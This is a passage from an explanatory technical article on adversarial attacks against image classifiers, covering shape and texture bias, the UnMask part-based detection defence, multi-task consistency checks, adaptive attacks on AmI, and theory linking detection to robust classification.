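The label changes even though the cat's ears, legs and tail stay in their usual places. However, the image is altered far more than it would be by an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The preference for texture over shape also depends on training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

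The share of shape answers, usually called shape bias, has become a standard measure, but recent work has found serious problems with it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 2026) point out that a network that correctly identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that correctly identifies 80% and 20%. Many of the combined images are also hard to recognise. When the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks they tested could choose from every class, the networks named the correct shape on only 4% of the images and the correct texture on 21%.

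Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that preferring texture in a conflict is different from needing it in an ordinary photograph. They damaged one kind of information at a time, rather than combining two objects, and measured the remaining accuracy. They either cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the tiles, or smoothed away fine surface detail. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered photographs. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

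| | 3 by 3 tiles shuffled | 6 by 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape (the shape of parts) rather than global shape (the shape of the whole object). The tile sizes make this plausible. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 3 by 3 grid has tiles about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold a dog's face, whereas a 6 by 6 grid will cut through many parts. The basic ResNet-50 classifies images fairly well when whole parts are moved around, but badly when the tiles break them up. People show the same pattern in a milder form, so tolerance of coarse rearrangement isn't unique to machines.

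Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that shuffling may hurt more than smoothing because it destroys more information of every kind. They therefore used a fixed set of handcrafted image statistics to measure how much each type of damage reduced the separation between classes. At comparable levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

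Blurring also weakens edges, so some of the lost accuracy may come from damage to shape. At one representative setting, a measure of how well edges survive fell to 57% of its original value. The question is therefore not yet settled in favour of texture, and Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks and images they tested.

### Classifiers that ignore arrangement

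A classifier can do well without information about arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that pool evidence from small patches of an image without using the spatial relations between distant patches. Geirhos and colleagues report that with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct ImageNet class was among a BagNet's five highest-scoring labels 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show most parts or how they fit together, the figure was still 70.0%.

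BagNets show that assigning ImageNet labels rarely requires knowing how an object's parts are arranged, but they don't show that ordinary networks ignore the arrangement. Baker and colleagues made a stronger claim about ordinary networks in the title of a 2018 paper, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. Newer networks differ too much for such a general claim to hold.

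*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks use the arrangement of parts. It used pairs of generated pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, for example. A network scores only if it labels both pictures correctly, and the chance rate is below 2%. BagNets scored close to chance. An ordinary vision transformer, a type of self-attention network, scored 23.6%, while a transformer of the same size trained on images with text scored 77.8%. Both transformers had an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%, so accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to whether a network uses arrangement.

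The researchers then interfered with one high-scoring transformer while it processed the pictures. The score fell sharply when they allowed each patch to exchange information only with its near neighbours in a middle layer, but hardly changed when they blocked the near neighbours and left the distant patches available. This is direct evidence that the network combines information from distant places in the picture.

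Adversarial training raised shape bias in this study but left the anagram score unchanged. A network can therefore become harder to fool, and look more shape-based on the usual measure, without getting better at using arrangement. However, the anagram test changes the apparent parts as well as their positions, because the patches aren't object parts. The same patch may show a wolf's ear in one picture and a piece of an elephant's leg in the other.

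### Traces of the target class

If non-robust features are real evidence for a class, a perturbation toward "bird" should contain some features of a bird, even if people can't see them. People often can see them when the classifier was adversarially trained. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021), Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues credit Tsipras and colleagues with finding visible features of the target class in perturbations against such networks. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, in which similar perturbations changed what people reported, are stronger evidence because they don't rely on researchers' impressions of the images.

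The evidence is more mixed for normally trained classifiers. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would push many different photographs toward one label, because they reasoned that a perturbation made for one photograph mostly reflects that photograph's peculiarities. Using 256 random images and an l2 budget of 10, they obtained patterns they could recognise as features of the target class, such as nails. They argue that this weakens the view that ordinary classifiers use evidence foreign to human vision.

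But unlike an ordinary attack, their procedure repeatedly strengthens the regions of the perturbation that most excite the network's deeper layers, and it keeps running after the attack has succeeded to make the patterns clearer. The patterns show that the network has some recognisable information about nails, but not that a typical perturbation fools it by adding a picture of a nail. Ordinary perturbations against such networks barely affected the people in Gaziv and colleagues' study.

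A perturbation can also affect a classifier systematically without resembling anything to a person. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) removed a perturbation from one small region of the image at a time and measured how the scores changed. Some regions of the perturbation mainly lowered the score of the true class, and others mainly raised the score of the target class. Their locations matched the areas that the network used as evidence for each class. An attack confined to the areas that mattered for the true class needed a much larger perturbation.

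The same researchers checked which units inside a network respond to nameable concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts. The units whose responses changed most under attack were more likely than randomly chosen units to match such a concept. An attack may therefore change the network's internal response to a part, such as a wheel, that is still in the photograph.

The relabelling experiment shows that a classifier can learn to label ordinary photographs from patterns that people don't notice, and BagNets show that a classifier can often label photographs without using the arrangement of parts. It is less certain how a typical attack changes the label from bicycle to bird. The attack may leave the network's evidence for wheels intact and outweigh it with faint patterns that the network treats as evidence for a bird, or it may suppress the evidence for wheels as well. A person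 sees the same bicycle either way, but a part detector that shares the classifier's internal features is more likely to miss the wheels in the second case.

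## Can a mismatch between label and parts reveal an attack?

If a classifier labels a photograph "bird" but a part detector finds wheels and a saddle in it, an attack is one possible cause. Freitas and colleagues based their defence, UnMask, on this comparison. It leaves the classifier unchanged and runs a part detector on the same image. When the label and the detected parts differ enough, UnMask raises an alarm and works out a new label from the parts.

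### From a list of parts to an alarm

The part detector is a Mask R-CNN, a network that gives each thing it finds a name, a box and a pixel mask. Researchers usually train such networks on whole objects, but Freitas and colleagues trained theirs on PASCAL-Part, which has 9,323 photographs with 180,423 masks that mark parts of objects. They merged the finest categories, such as 18 kinds of leg, which left 44 part names.

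The detector makes many mistakes even without an attacker. Its mean average precision, a standard score that penalises both missing parts and detecting parts that aren't there, was 0.56 out of 1, similar to Mask R-CNN's scores on other data.

UnMask also needs a table of the parts that each class should have. A simplified one is enough for the bicycle:

| Class | Expected parts |
|---|---|
| Bicycle | frame, handlebars, pedals, saddle, wheel |
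| Motorbike | handlebars, headlight, saddle, wheel |
| Bird | beak, head, leg, tail, wing |

(In the real table, a conversion error turned the handlebars of bicycles and motorbikes into "hand". It did little harm, because the experiments used neither class.)

UnMask compares the parts found with the parts expected by their Jaccard similarity, the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

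s = |found ∩ expected| / |found ∪ expected|

The distance is d = 1 − s, and UnMask raises an alarm if d is at least as large as a threshold t.

Suppose the classifier labels the attacked bicycle "bird", and the detector finds a frame, handlebars, a saddle and a wheel but misses the pedals. None of these four parts is among the five expected of a bird, so s = 0/9 = 0 and d = 1, which triggers an alarm at any threshold. UnMask then compares the found parts with every class in the table. The similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 for a bicycle, 3/5 = 0.6 for a motorbike and 0 for a bird, so UnMask changes the label to "bicycle".

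(The 2020 paper contains two slips that could confuse anyone who implements it. Its prose reverses the alarm rule, and its pseudocode relabels with the least similar class. The rules given above are the coherent ones.)

If nobody had attacked the photograph, the label would have been "bicycle" and the distance 0.2, under a threshold of, say, 0.5. But another unattacked photograph might show only a wheel and a saddle, with the rest of the bicycle hidden behind a parked car. Then s = 2/5 and d = 0.6, and UnMask raises a false alarm. A rider can also cause a false alarm. If the detector adds an arm, a hand, a head and a leg to the original four parts, the similarity to a bicycle falls from 0.8 to 4/9, or 0.44. Freitas and colleagues avoided this second problem by testing only on pictures that contain a single class.

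They describe parts as robust features, using the definition from Ilyas and colleagues, and give a formula for ideal training data in which only recognisable parts predict the label. Drawing a mask around a wheel doesn't produce such data, though. The pixels inside the mask still contain any faint patterns that tend to accompany wheels, and Mask R-CNN can learn from them. The part detector's reliance on robust features is therefore an assumption of the design.

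### Results under attack

Freitas and colleagues protected two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, on four sets of classes. They chose the sets to vary the number of classes and the share of parts that classes have in common. The reported overlaps are 6.89% (2 of 29 parts), 50% (9 of 18), 23.53% (8 of 34) and 29.41% (10 of 34).

They used PGD and a momentum attack called MI-FGSM, each under an l∞ and an l2 budget, for four attacks in total. MI-FGSM adds each new gradient to a running total and steps in the direction of that total. It won the targeted and untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017, and its perturbations tend to transfer well to other models. They ran each attack at two strengths, 8 and 16 out of 255 for l∞, and 300 and 600 on the same pixel scale for l2. All the attacks were untargeted and gray-box, so the attacker didn't know that UnMask existed.

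To measure detection, the researchers mixed successfully attacked images with an equal number of unattacked ones. In the result they quote most, UnMask caught 96.75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9.66% of unattacked images. This result is for one threshold setting and one attack (momentum with an l2 budget of 300), on the class set with the least overlap. That set had about 2,350 images of each kind, so UnMask missed roughly 76 attacks and raised 227 false alarms.

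A more general measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a larger distance than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Random guessing gives 0.5. With DenseNet-121 and the same class set, the AUC was between 0.95 and 0.97 for all eight combinations of attack and strength.

Relabelling suffered much more from strong attacks. The table shows the share of images whose final label was correct when UnMask protected the ResNet-50. All three attack columns use l∞ budgets.

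| Classes | Shared parts | No attack | PGD, ε = 16 | Momentum, ε = 8 | Momentum, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 29 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 9 of 18 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 8 of 34 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 10 of 34 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Without UnMask, the ResNet-50 labelled 97% or 98% of unattacked images correctly, but it labelled none correctly under either momentum attack in the table. UnMask corrects the label for more than half of the images even in the worst case. The abstract's figure of up to 93% correct comes from a much weaker attack, PGD with an l2 budget of 300.

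### How many alarms are real

In a test where half of the images were attacked, the false-alarm rate was 9.66% and 91% of alarms were real. Hardly any system outside a laboratory is attacked that often, so with the same detector, a smaller share of its alarms would be real.

Suppose instead that attackers have altered 1 image in 100. Out of 10,000 images, 100 are attacked and UnMask catches about 97 of them. It also raises false alarms on 9.66% of the other 9,900, or about 956. The share of alarms that are real is

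97 / (97 + 956) ≈ 0.09

If attackers have altered 1 image in 100, about 9% of the images UnMask flags will be altered ones. If they have altered only 1 in 1,000, the share drops to about 1%. For half of the flagged images to be altered ones at the 1-in-100 rate, UnMask would have to cut its false-alarm rate to just under 1% without missing more attacks.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it only relabels the image, a false alarm may do no harm, because the parts usually identify the right class. UnMask's accuracy on unattacked images was 4 to 6 percentage points below that of ResNet-50 alone, a small drop given how many false alarms there were. If each alarm makes a car brake or requires a person to inspect the image, the same false-alarm rate would make the system very hard to use.

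### Classes that share parts

If the attacker changes the bicycle's label to "motorbike" rather than "bird", the detector finds the same frame, handlebars, saddle and wheel, but three of these also belong to a motorbike, so the distance is now 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 misses the attack. A threshold of 0.4 catches it but still flags the unattacked photograph of a bicycle behind a parked car, whose distance is 0.6. Any threshold low enough to catch this attack will raise false alarms on unattacked pictures with a few hidden parts.

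Relabelling is fragile for the same reason. If the detector misses a bicycle's frame as well as its pedals, the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6 for a bicycle and 3/4 = 0.75 for a motorbike, so the bicycle is wrongly relabelled as a motorbike.

Freitas and colleagues call the overlap in parts between classes, rather than the number of classes, a dominant factor in UnMask's accuracy. Their detection results support this, since UnMask detected attacks better with five classes that share 8 of 34 parts than with three classes that share 9 of 18. The relabelling results are less clear. The five classes that share 10 of 34 parts overlap less than the three that share 9 of 18, but their ResNet-50 figures are lower under every attack. With more classes, there are more wrong classes that a damaged list of parts could match, so both factors probably matter.

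The researchers argue that UnMask only needs to perform well when classes share few parts. They write that in many applications, confusing a dog with a cat matters much less than confusing a car with a person, and designers can choose classes with little overlap. This is reasonable for some systems, but the application often dictates the classes. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign both consist of a plate with markings on a pole, and two species of bird both have a beak, wings and a tail. If two classes have identical lists of parts, UnMask can't detect a switch between them at any threshold. An untargeted attack can cause such a switch by accident.

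### Why the part detector kept working

A person would have had little trouble finding the parts in these attacked images. At ε = 16, the contrast across an edge falls by at most 0.13 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The larger l2 budget, about 2.4 on the same scale, is too small to erase a part of 10 by 10 pixels with a contrast of 0.3. The detector may have kept working because the parts were still there.

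The attacker computed every perturbation using only the classifier, so none was optimized to hide a wheel or create a beak. The experiment showed that perturbations made for one network transfer rather weakly to another, but it did not measure how hard the parts are to attack.

The results suggest this reading. In the first row of the relabelling table, accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.68 under a momentum attack that did not target parts. A person could still see the wheels and wings as clearly as before, so the drop must come from the detector's sensitivity to the perturbation.

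An earlier version of UnMask points the same way. Freitas, Chen and Chau (2019), in *Extracting Knowledge For Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep Learning*, compared PGD with the single-step fast gradient sign method at ε = 16. Both attacks reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 0% accuracy. On the class set with the least overlap, UnMask then recovered the correct label for 90.8% of images after PGD but only 74.4% after the single-step attack. The cruder attack did more harm to the defence, and the researchers put this down to the better transfer of single-step attacks. (Sheer size may also contribute, since the single-step attack moves nearly every value by the full budget and PGD need not.)

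The 2020 paper gives the same explanation for the success of the momentum attack. But that attack takes many steps, so its running total of gradients more likely explains why it transfers well.

Xiong's master's thesis from Leiden, *Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep learning* (2021), reports that the original UnMask system averaged 61.88% correct labels under the l∞ momentum attack at ε = 16. These scores agree with those of Freitas and colleagues almost to the last digit, so they shouldn't count as an independent replication. Xiong then replaced the DenseNet-121 classifier with a ResNet-101 that had four extra blocks for filtering noise out of the network's internal features, and the average rose to 77.42%. The attacker knew nothing about UnMask in either case.

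Xiong attributes the gain to the filtering blocks, but some of it may come from the classifier itself, which averaged 18% accuracy over all eight attacks without UnMask, compared with 6% for the original. The attacker also computed the perturbations on a different network, and they may have transferred less well to the part detector. The thesis doesn't separate the two explanations. If the perturbations did transfer less well, the apparent robustness of the parts depends on which classifier the attacker targeted.

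Weak transfer also complicates the comparison with adversarial training. Averaged over all attacks and class sets, UnMask was about 31 percentage points more accurate than adversarially trained classifiers. However, UnMask's second network faced only perturbations computed on another network, whereas the threat model implies that the attacker computed perturbations directly on the adversarially trained classifiers. The researchers also trained those classifiers with ε = 4 but attacked them at 8 and 16.

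Under the l∞ momentum attack at ε = 16, with DenseNet-121 and the least overlap, UnMask gave only 69% of images the right label, but its AUC for detection was still 0.96. Detection requires only that the parts found don't match the false label. If a bicycle is mislabeled as a bird and the perturbation makes the detector miss every bicycle part, the similarity to a bird is still 0 and UnMask still flags the image. To avoid this, the attacker has to make the detector find a beak and wings, which no attack in these experiments tried to do.

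### Checks between other vision tasks

The same idea works without parts. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare the outputs of two networks that a self-driving car might already run. An object detection network puts a labelled box around each car or pedestrian, and an instance segmentation network also marks each object's pixels. The consistency check pairs an object from one network with an object from the other if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. Typically, the area common to both boxes must be at least half of the total area they cover. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity again, applied to areas.

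Chen and colleagues calculate the share of each network's objects that have a match and take the harmonic mean of the two shares. With m matches, and with N₁ and N₂ objects from the two networks, this simplifies to

C = 2m / (N₁ + N₂)

If one network finds ten objects and the other finds eight, and six of them match, C is 12/18, or 0.67. An image with a low C triggers an alarm.

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 driving photographs from the BDD100k collection using PGD with 40 steps and ε = 16/255. They tested 30 pairs made from six detection and five segmentation networks. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95 and the best reached 0.999. They call the attacker white-box because it knows the weights of the network under attack. But in these main tests the attacker targets only one of the two networks and ignores the check, so the attack is gray-box with respect to the defence.

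In the best pairs, the perturbation also damaged the second network. An attack on a detection network with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) cut its mean average precision from 30.2 to 0.18 out of 100. The same perturbation cut the precision of a segmentation network with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. A segmentation network built on a different architecture, a Swin transformer, lost less precision, falling from 21.0 to 9.4. Perturbations therefore transfer strongly between two networks with different tasks if they share an architecture. The check still worked for the two ResNet-50 networks because they made different mistakes. For example, the detection network falsely detected far more riders and motorcycles.

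In UnMask, a part detector with the classifier's architecture could fail to detect the wheels and still reveal the attack, but it would be of little use for relabelling the image.

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks on both networks. A joint attack raises the sum of the two networks' losses. Their adaptive attack adds a term that rewards agreement between the networks, and β sets the weight of this term relative to the errors. The table gives each network's mean average precision and the average consistency.

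| Attack | Detection | Segmentation | Consistency C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detection network only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation network only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both networks | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both networks and the check | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The attacker easily fooled both networks but had more trouble making them agree on the same false objects. Knowing about the check let the attacker raise C from 0.34 to 0.52 while barely weakening the attack. The AUC fell as β rose, and was 0.95 at β = 0.995. This is better evidence than UnMask's, because the attacker knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

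This is only one adaptive attack, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed agreement term might do more damage. The term compares the networks' raw proposals, before duplicates are discarded, whereas the check compares the final objects. The scores on unattacked images also match those of a pair with different backbones, so the adaptive figures in the table are probably weak evidence about the similar pairs that the researchers recommend. Networks with similar features may be easier to push toward the same mistake.

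The attacks also caused errors all over the picture, which makes them easier to notice. A score for the whole image can miss a single important error. Suppose a street scene contains 20 objects and an attacker hides one pedestrian from the detection network only. The other 19 objects still match, so C = 38/39, or 0.97, which is higher than the average for unattacked images. Chen and colleagues did catch a printed stop sign that their detection network missed from 20 and 25 metres away while the segmentation network still found it. That disagreement would bring C down to 0 in a scene with no other objects, but it would barely change the score on a busy street.

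## Does the check hold when the attacker knows about it?

In the UnMask paper, Freitas and colleagues claim that changing all the parts is much harder than changing the label, but their experiments couldn't test this because the attacker didn't target the part detector. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) point out in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* that the UnMask paper contains no test against an adaptive attacker.

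According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), such a test should come only after the defender has completely specified the defence. Simple arithmetic and attacks on similar systems give some idea of how UnMask would fare.

### What several changes cost

Suppose that each thing the attacker needs is a condition on one score. The score for "bird" must overtake the score for "bicycle", the score for "saddle" must fall below the level at which the detector reports a saddle, and so on. Near the original photograph, each score changes roughly in proportion to the perturbation δ, so the i-th condition is

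gᵢ·δ ≥ m

where the margin m is how far the score has to move and gᵢ is the gradient, the direction in pixel space that moves it fastest. Assume for simplicity that every condition has the same margin and that every gradient has the same length, g. The smallest perturbation that meets one condition then has an l2 norm of m/g.

The price of k conditions depends on the angles between their gradients. If the gradients coincide, one perturbation of size m/g meets every condition. If they are orthogonal (at right angles), a step along one does nothing for the others. The attacker has to add up k separate steps, and by Pythagoras' theorem the total is √k·m/g. Gradients can also conflict, for example if hiding the saddle makes the detector less likely to report a beak. The attacker then has to spend part of the budget on undoing this damage. When every pair of gradients has the same cosine c, which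 is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles, the smallest perturbation is

‖δ‖₂ = (m/g) · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) )

| Cosine between gradients | Price of nine conditions, as a multiple of one |
|---|---|
| 1 (they coincide) | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 3.0 |
| −0.1 (they conflict) | 6.7 |

In the earlier example, the detector finds a bicycle's frame, handlebars, saddle and wheel, while a bird should have a beak, head, leg, tail and wing. Hiding four parts and adding five makes nine conditions, so if they are orthogonal they cost three times as much as one. (The label is a tenth condition, which raises the multiple to 3.2.)

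Tripling the perturbation an attacker needs protects the system only if the limit on perturbation size is low. Freitas and colleagues used l2 limits of about 1.2 and 2.4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If meeting one condition requires a perturbation of 0.5, meeting nine requires 1.5, which exceeds the smaller limit but not the larger. If one condition requires only 0.1, nine require 0.3, which is well within both limits.

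The attacker may also need fewer than nine conditions. UnMask compares only the names of parts, so renaming the four that the detector finds would be enough. If the detector labels them as a beak, a head, a tail and a wing, they match four of a bird's five expected parts, and the distance is 0.2, the same as for an unattacked bicycle whose pedals the detector misses. Including the classifier's label, the attacker must meet five conditions, which gives a multiple of 2.2, although renaming a part may take a larger change than hiding it.

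Under an l∞ budget, an attacker can sometimes meet extra conditions without a larger ε. Suppose the score for each part depends only on that part's pixels. The attacker can then use the full ε on both the wheel and the saddle, because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, and meeting all the conditions takes only the ε needed for the hardest one. If all nine conditions instead depend on the same pixel values, and the signs of their slopes agree or disagree at random, the attacker needs about 3.7 times the ε needed for one condition.

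### Changing every output at once

A segmentation network gives a label to every pixel, so an attacker has far more outputs to change than in a list of parts. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked such networks, as well as detection networks that label boxes. They treated each pixel or candidate box as a separate target, chose a wrong class for it, and looked for a small perturbation that minimises

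Σ over targets of (score of the correct class − score of the chosen wrong class)

The table shows results for one network of each type. The segmentation score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes, and the detection score is mean average precision. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Network | Original images | Attacked images | Same perturbations, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
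| Segmentation (FCN-VGG) | 65.5 | 4.1 | 65.5 |
| Detection (FR-VGG-07) | 69.1 | 5.9 | 68.7 |

Shuffling the rows and columns of a perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern, made the attack harmless. The perturbations' root-mean-square change per colour value averaged only less than half a unit out of 255 over the test images, though some individual values changed by much more.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra output adds an orthogonal condition. An object that fills a quarter of a 224 by 224 picture covers 12,544 pixels, and meeting 12,544 orthogonal conditions would take a perturbation 112 times as large as meeting one. More likely, the conditions largely coincide, because neighbouring pixels get their labels from overlapping areas of the image and these networks first predict a coarse map and then enlarge it. The parts of a bicycle are further apart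 and have different names, so their gradients probably coincide less.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether one perturbation could fool several networks. Perturbations made for one architecture usually had little effect on another, so the researchers assumed that the two sets of perturbations were roughly orthogonal. They added together the perturbations for two detection networks and two segmentation networks. The sum cut the detection scores from 56.8 to 5.1 and from 68.9 to 5.9, and the segmentation scores from 35.7 to 4.5 and from 54.9 to 5.1.

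The sizes allow a rough check of the √k rule. On the researchers' scale, the four separate perturbations measured 2.4, 1.5, 2.6 and 2.9 thousandths. If they were orthogonal, their sum would measure 4.8. It measured 4.0, although the averages come from different sets of images. Fooling all four networks took a perturbation only about 1.4 times as large as fooling the one network that needed the largest perturbation.

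UnMask has two networks, neither trained to resist attacks. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could make both wrong with little extra effort. But to avoid an alarm, the two wrong outputs also have to match each other. The scores in the table show that the outputs were wrong, but not that the attacker's chosen classes replaced the correct ones. Xie and colleagues' evidence of finer control is two examples in which the segmentation contains regions labelled as aeroplane and bus.

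In Chen and colleagues' driving experiments, the attacker had trouble making the two networks agree, but that check also compared the positions of objects. UnMask ignores where the parts are and how many of each there are, so it should be easier to fool.

### Imitating another picture inside the network

An attacker can also target the internal features from which a network computes its outputs. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took pairs of unrelated photographs, such as a car and a dog. They perturbed the first photograph (the source) so that its features at a chosen layer of the network became as close as possible to those of the second (the guide). With φ for the features at that layer, the attacker tries to

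minimise ‖φ(source + δ) − φ(guide)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10/255

This objective does not include a label, but the label changed anyway. On 100 random pairs, the network CaffeNet gave the attacked image the guide's label 95% of the time and never gave it the source's. Other networks gave it the guide's label 97% to 100% of the time. The researchers found no case in which a person could see the guide in the attacked image.

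In the chosen layer of CaffeNet, which has 4,096 values, the perturbation reduced the distance between the attacked image's features and the guide's to about 12% of its original value. In 71% of pairs, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbors in feature space. Attacks on the label alone have a similar but weaker effect. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), most of them move an image's internal representation away from its original class and toward real images of the target class.

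Sabour and colleagues did not try to read parts from the altered features. But a part detector that took its input from this layer would receive almost the same numbers for the attacked car as for the dog, and would presumably detect a dog's parts. Those parts would match the label, so a consistency check would miss the attack. A defender who lets the classifier and the part detector share layers, perhaps to save computation, would therefore make the attack much easier.

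UnMask's detector is a separate network, which gives it some protection. Images made against one network fooled the others 54% of the time on average, but the other networks usually didn't give them the guide's label, so the attacker would have to imitate a bird in both networks at once. Early layers were also harder to manipulate. At the second convolutional layer of CaffeNet, the distance fell only to 66%, and pictures reconstructed from early layers still looked more like the source, so a detector that relies on early layers might be harder to mislead in this way.

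The attack also did not always work on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it sometimes needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible. It often failed at this layer on a version of CaffeNet trained further on a narrow set of images.

One of their experiments also gives reason to be cautious about the √k rule. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source and computed perturbations on that. These perturbations never reduced the distance to the guide below 80% of its original value. Estimates from a linear model can therefore be badly wrong about what an attacker using the real network will achieve.

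### A check on eyes, noses and mouths

AmI, from *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018), is a defence for face recognition that resembles UnMask, and researchers have attacked it directly. It is based on the idea that a correct identification should depend on features people can see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Instead of using a separate part detector, it searches the face recognition network for neurons that respond to these features.

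To find the neurons for the nose, they replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and record which neurons change the most. They then paste the original nose into photographs of other people and record which neurons change the least. Neurons in both groups are the "witnesses" for the nose. Ten photographs are enough for this step, and each feature has fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer.

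AmI then runs two versions of the network, the original and a copy that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other strongly active neurons. If the two versions identify different people, AmI raises an alarm. Tao and colleagues report that it detected 94% of attacked images on average across seven kinds of attack, none of which took AmI into account, and raised false alarms on 9.91% of unattacked images.

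The AmI paper's results raise doubts about its explanation of why the method works. Against attacks that paste a visible patch into the image, strengthening the witness neurons caught only 8% or 19%, depending on the target, while weakening the other neurons caught 94% or 97%. For these attacks at least, AmI seems to succeed mostly by disturbing the rest of the network rather than by using evidence from eyes and noses.

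The abstract of Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) is a single word, "No." Carlini computed perturbations on the original network alone, with an l∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. He targeted a random wrong person each time and tried again until the strengthened copy identified the image as the same wrong person. This worked for every image, so AmI detected 0% of the final attacked images, although it flags some unattacked ones.

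The two results are less contradictory than they look. The median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, then

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 0.03

A single attempt would fail about 97% of the time, close to the 94% that Tao and colleagues measured. They counted single attempts, while Carlini let the attacker keep trying until one succeeded.

Carlini calls his attack oblivious to the defence because he computed the perturbations without using AmI, but the attacker still needed AmI's verdict to know when to stop. A system that allowed each user only one attempt might do quite well against someone without a copy of AmI. A white-box attacker has a copy, so they can make all 25 attempts in private and submit only the last. Carlini's result also covers only untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show that an attacker could pass as a particular person.

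Ma, Ye and Mehnaz partly defend AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023). They generated 6,705 attacked images with Carlini's code and confirmed that AmI detected none of the successful ones. Then they lowered one setting, which controls how strongly AmI boosts the witnesses, from its default of 60 to 5, and AmI detected all of the same images.

This doesn't answer Carlini's objection, because the attacker had selected those images to pass the detector at the old setting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that if the defender modifies the defence, an adaptive attack has to take the new version into account. Ma and colleagues didn't repeat the attack with the setting at 5. They also don't report how many unattacked images AmI flags at that setting, and stronger boosting could easily make the two versions of the network disagree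 about those too.

They also cast doubt on the original results. With the default setting, AmI detected only 19% and 40% of the patch attacks, compared with the 97% and 98% that Tao and colleagues reported. Ma and colleagues could match the published figures only by choosing a different setting for each kind of attack, which would require a defender to know which attack was coming.

AmI's failure is typical of defences that try to detect attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that attacked images need not have the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to them. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

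Even a test that its designers call adaptive may be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the papers proposing them had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tuned to each defence. For UnMask, one failed attempt to change the label and the detected parts together would therefore be weak evidence that no attack can do so.

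### What a reliable check would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting an attack is closely connected to labelling the attacked image correctly, although many researchers have assumed that detection is easier. Suppose a system can either label an image or reject it. The system is robust at distance ε for a photograph x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn any such system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

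Say that the system is robust at ε = 8/255 for the bicycle photograph, and that an attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the original system on the attacked image. If the system gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
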